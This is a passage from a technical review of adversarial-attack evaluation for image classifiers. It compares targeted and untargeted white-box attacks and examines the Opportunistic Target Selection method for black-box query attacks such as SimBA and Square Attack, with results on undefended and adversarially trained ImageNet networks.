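Xie and colleagues tested most directly what a good untargeted run misses by running PMA on ten CIFAR-10 networks and then adding each of 16 other attacks separately. On every network, a version of targeted APGD broke the most additional images. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss lowered accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.23 points on nine networks and by 0.52 points on the tenth, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers. Adding another untargeted attack usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

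However, neither trying nine targets nor running AutoAttack breaks every image that can be broken. When Xie and colleagues ran all 17 attacks in sequence, accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack on nine of the ten networks, and 0.99 points lower on the mixed network. So an untargeted attack that matches the nine-target result can still overestimate robustness.

Targeted runs also add little on the networks in these tests, where the gap between untargeted DLR and nine targets is at most about 2 points. In AutoAttack's 2020 comparison, the gap was about 12 points on two networks with imbalanced gradients. Al-Najjar and Jelasity didn't test Variant A+ on such networks, so an evaluator facing a new kind of defence has little basis for leaving out the targeted runs.

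## One guessed target in a black-box attack

Most of the attacks described so far compute gradients from the network's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines the setting as one in which the attacker can send the classifier any image and receives the probability of every class, but can't compute a gradient. Each image sent is one query, which takes one forward pass.

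Queries can also cost money. In 2018, the image-recognition service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million-query attack would cost $2,400. Researchers usually allow 10,000 queries per image, because an attacker without gradients has to find useful changes by trial and error.

Aiming for a particular wrong class takes many more queries than accepting any wrong class. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 197 queries for untargeted runs on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network, and 4,584 for runs towards a random class. If attacks towards nine classes all fail after 10,000 queries each, they use 90,000 queries on one image, 50 times the number of passes in nine targeted APGD runs. At Clarifai's 2018 price, those queries would cost $216, and trying all 999 wrong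 classes would cost about $24,000.

A black-box attack can't use MALT to choose better targets either, because MALT ranks the classes by their gradients. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, propose guessing one target class early in the attack and keeping it, which takes far fewer queries than trying every class.

### Class drift

The method is meant for attacks that use only the probability of the true class. One is SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). It picks a random direction, such as one pixel or one wave pattern, and adds a small amount of it to the image. If the probability of the true class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount. This takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

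Square Attack normally uses the margin loss, but it can also run on cross-entropy. Random search only checks whether the loss has improved, so with cross-entropy it keeps a change exactly when SimBA's rule would.

Suppose a classifier gives a cat picture the probabilities in the first row below, and the attack tries three changes to the picture. The logit gap is the cat logit minus the dog logit, which equals the logarithm of the cat probability divided by the dog probability.

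| | Cat (true) | Dog | Truck | Others | Logit gap | True-class rule | Margin loss | Dog as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 | | | |
| Change A | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.38 | keep | reject | reject |
| Change B | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | reject | keep | keep |
| Change C | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.34 | reject | reject | keep |

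The true-class rule keeps change A, which moves probability from dog to truck and leaves the picture further from an error. It rejects change B, which brings the picture much closer to an error. If the next accepted change raises the probability of dog again, it may undo part of change A's effect. Tariolle and Yger call this class drift. They expect it to be worst on ImageNet, where the probability taken from the true class can spread over 999 other classes.

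The margin loss doesn't waste queries in this way. The leading wrong class may still change during the attack, but the attack keeps an edit to the image only if it narrows the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong-class score.

### Committing to the leading class

Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS) wraps around an existing attack:

1. Run the attack untargeted for a few iterations.
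2. Find the wrong class with the highest probability.
3. Make that class the target, and from then on keep only changes that raise its probability.
4. Stop when the classifier gives any wrong label or the iterations run out.

The attack starts without a fixed target and chooses one later, like the white-box attacks that switch losses. It never changes its target after step 3. One version switches to a target after a fixed number of iterations. The version used for the main experiments switches once the same class has led for several accepted changes in a row, usually 8 or 10. Tariolle and Yger found no significant difference between switching after 5 iterations and after 500, and recommend switching after a fixed number because it is simpler.

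OTS has been described as a substitute for the margin loss, but this is only approximately right. Change C raises the dog probability, so OTS would keep it, even though the cat probability rises by more and the gap between them widens.

### Results on five undefended networks

Tariolle and Yger tested SimBA, Square Attack with cross-entropy, and Bandits, which uses queries to estimate the gradient. They attacked 100 images on each of five standard ImageNet networks, allowing perturbations of up to 8/255. SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 iterations per image and Bandits had 5,000.

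Each attack ran in three modes, for a total of 4,500 runs: untargeted, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target, the class that the untargeted run from the same random seed had ended at. The oracle isn't the best possible target. The table gives the percentage of images that SimBA and Bandits broke in each mode. It leaves out Square Attack, which broke every image on four of the networks in all three modes. On ResNet-50, it broke 81% of the images untargeted, 94% with OTS and 95% with the oracle target.

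| Network | SimBA, untargeted | SimBA, OTS | SimBA, oracle | Bandits, untargeted | Bandits, OTS | Bandits, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 70% | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 51% | 28% | 24% | 25% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 89% | 49% | 41% | 43% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 93% | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 78% | 47% | 46% | 47% |

Most of the benefit came from ResNet-50, where OTS raised SimBA's success rate by 27 points and Square Attack's by 13. On the other networks, SimBA gained between 1 and 6 points. Repeating the ResNet-50 experiment with five random seeds and 15,000 iterations gave a significant improvement every time, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

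OTS also lowered Square Attack's average over the five networks from 1,076 to 759 iterations, with failed runs counted at the full iteration limit. It lowered SimBA's average less, from 5,426 to 5,164.

This ResNet-50 may be unusually hard to attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.7% of their images with half the perturbation budget, averaging 652 queries per successful run. Tariolle and Yger's margin-loss runs averaged 1,453 iterations with the larger budget. The two networks may have been trained differently, in which case the 27-point gain might not occur on another ResNet-50.

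Bandits gained nothing from OTS and lost 8 points on VGG-16. Tariolle and Yger conclude that estimating the gradient already gives an attack enough direction. But their Bandits runs broke only 25% of the images on ResNet-50, while Andriushchenko and colleagues report 98.6% for the same attack with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and 10,000 queries. Tariolle and Yger's smaller perturbation budget must explain part of the difference, but their attack settings may also have been poor, and a badly tuned attack can't show whether a target would help a well-tuned one.

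### The margin loss gives the same gain

If the class drift explanation is right, a target should not help an attack that already uses the margin loss. Tariolle and Yger tested this with Square Attack on ResNet-50, using 15,000 iterations.

| Square Attack on ResNet-50 | Images broken | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy with OTS | 98.0% | 1,791 |
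| Cross-entropy, oracle target | 99.0% | 1,865 |
| Margin loss, untargeted | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Margin loss with OTS | 98.7% | 1,583 |

The prediction holds, since OTS added nothing to the margin loss. (A share of 98.7% is impossible with 100 images and fits 74 out of 75, so the margin-loss runs probably used fewer images, and small differences in the iterations mean little.)

An attacker could therefore get the same benefit by changing the loss. Tariolle and Yger object that the margin loss needs the logits at every iteration, while OTS needs to know the leading class only once. However, an attacker who sees the probabilities can compute the logit gap exactly, as in the cat example. OTS also needs scores throughout, because it has to read the target's probability at every query after the switch. Tariolle and Yger didn't run the natural comparison, SimBA with the margin loss. *Dashed Line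 Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from these attacks, describes minimising the margin loss as the typical approach, so OTS should add little to most attacks of this kind.

### Random targets and the clean image's runner-up

The choice of target class affects an attack's success. When Tariolle and Yger gave the attacks a random wrong class on ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate dropped from 43% to 14% and Square Attack's from 81% to 53%. The attacks may have failed more often because a random target takes more queries than the limit allowed. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiment on Inception v3, every run towards a random class succeeded when it was allowed 100,000 queries.

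The exploration phase matters much less. With SimBA, targeting the clean image's leading wrong class from the first iteration broke 79% of the images, compared with 80% for OTS. With Square Attack, both methods broke 96%. The SimBA figures are higher than the 70% in the main table, so the settings must have differed. SimBA's changes are so small that OTS chose the clean image's leading wrong class in every run. For SimBA, OTS is therefore the same as top-1 targeting, the form of AutoAttack's ranking that tries only one class.

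Square Attack's changes are larger, and OTS chose the clean image's leading class in only 64% of its runs. Five untargeted iterations before the switch raised its success rate from 96% to 99%. Tariolle and Yger reasonably see this as a precaution that adds almost nothing to the attack's length, but the gain is three images out of 100, which could easily be chance.

OTS nearly matched the oracle even though the two often chose different classes. For SimBA and Square Attack, they agreed in only 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the network. On an undefended network, an attack can usually reach several classes, so OTS can do well without choosing the best one.

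### Adversarially trained networks

On networks trained to resist attack, the guessed target made no measurable difference. Tariolle and Yger attacked two such ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, using 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of the images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. The untargeted, OTS and oracle modes did not differ significantly.

They attribute this to how hard the images were to attack. On the undefended ResNet-50, many images took between 100 and 5,000 iterations, so using a target could reduce the number needed. On the robust one, the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or reached the limit without succeeding. Untargeted runs failed on 22 images, and OTS and oracle runs on 21 each.

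Nine or ten of the 50 images took more than 100 iterations to break, about a third of the 28 or 29 that broke. An evaluator who stopped attacking each image after 100 iterations would count 31 or 32 images as robust instead of 22, or about 63% instead of 44%.

Stopping at the first error already keeps the number of iterations low for easy images. The 18 or 19 images misclassified within 100 iterations took fewer than 2,000 iterations in total, while the 22 that were never misclassified took 220,000, if the limit was 10,000 per image as in the main experiment. Choosing a target that fools the easy images sooner can therefore save very few iterations. Trying nine targets on each of the 22 remaining images would take another two million queries, or about $4,750 at Clarifai's 2018 price.

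### Why extra targets still help with gradients

When an attacker has gradients, trying more target classes breaks more images on robust networks. On the robust ImageNet network in AutoAttack's 2020 comparison, nine targets broke an extra 5% to 7% of the correctly classified images, compared with five untargeted restarts.

A gain of that size would be about three of the 50 images. Even if OTS had broken every image the untargeted attack broke and three more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. The experiment was therefore too small to detect such a gain and could rule out only a large one, like the 27 points on the undefended ResNet-50.

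The two experiments also use targets differently. OTS targets the class that the untargeted run already favours, and the oracle targets the class where that run ended. Neither mode tries a class that the untargeted run passed over. In white-box attacks, the extra errors come largely from those other classes, as in the one-input example where the attack can't reach the wrong class with the highest logit. Testing one target therefore doesn't measure what the other eight would add.

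An image that survives a random search isn't necessarily robust. Tariolle and Yger call such images "genuinely infeasible", but white-box results suggest that some can be broken. On the same robust ImageNet network, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack left 46.8% of the images unbroken, compared with 27.7% for nine targeted runs that used gradients. Those runs must have broken at least two fifths of the images that Square Attack missed.

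The results are similar at the larger budget of 8/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 against changes of up to 4/255. In *Robustness (Python Library)*, they report that it classified 62.42% of unaltered images correctly, and 12.73% after a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. That attack broke about 80% of the images the network had got right, compared with 56% to 58% for Square Attack on Tariolle and Yger's robust ResNet-50. If the two networks are similar, about half of the 22 failed images have adversarial versions that the search didn't find. Nine targeted APGD runs on each of the 22 would take at most 40,000 passes and show how many the random search had missed.
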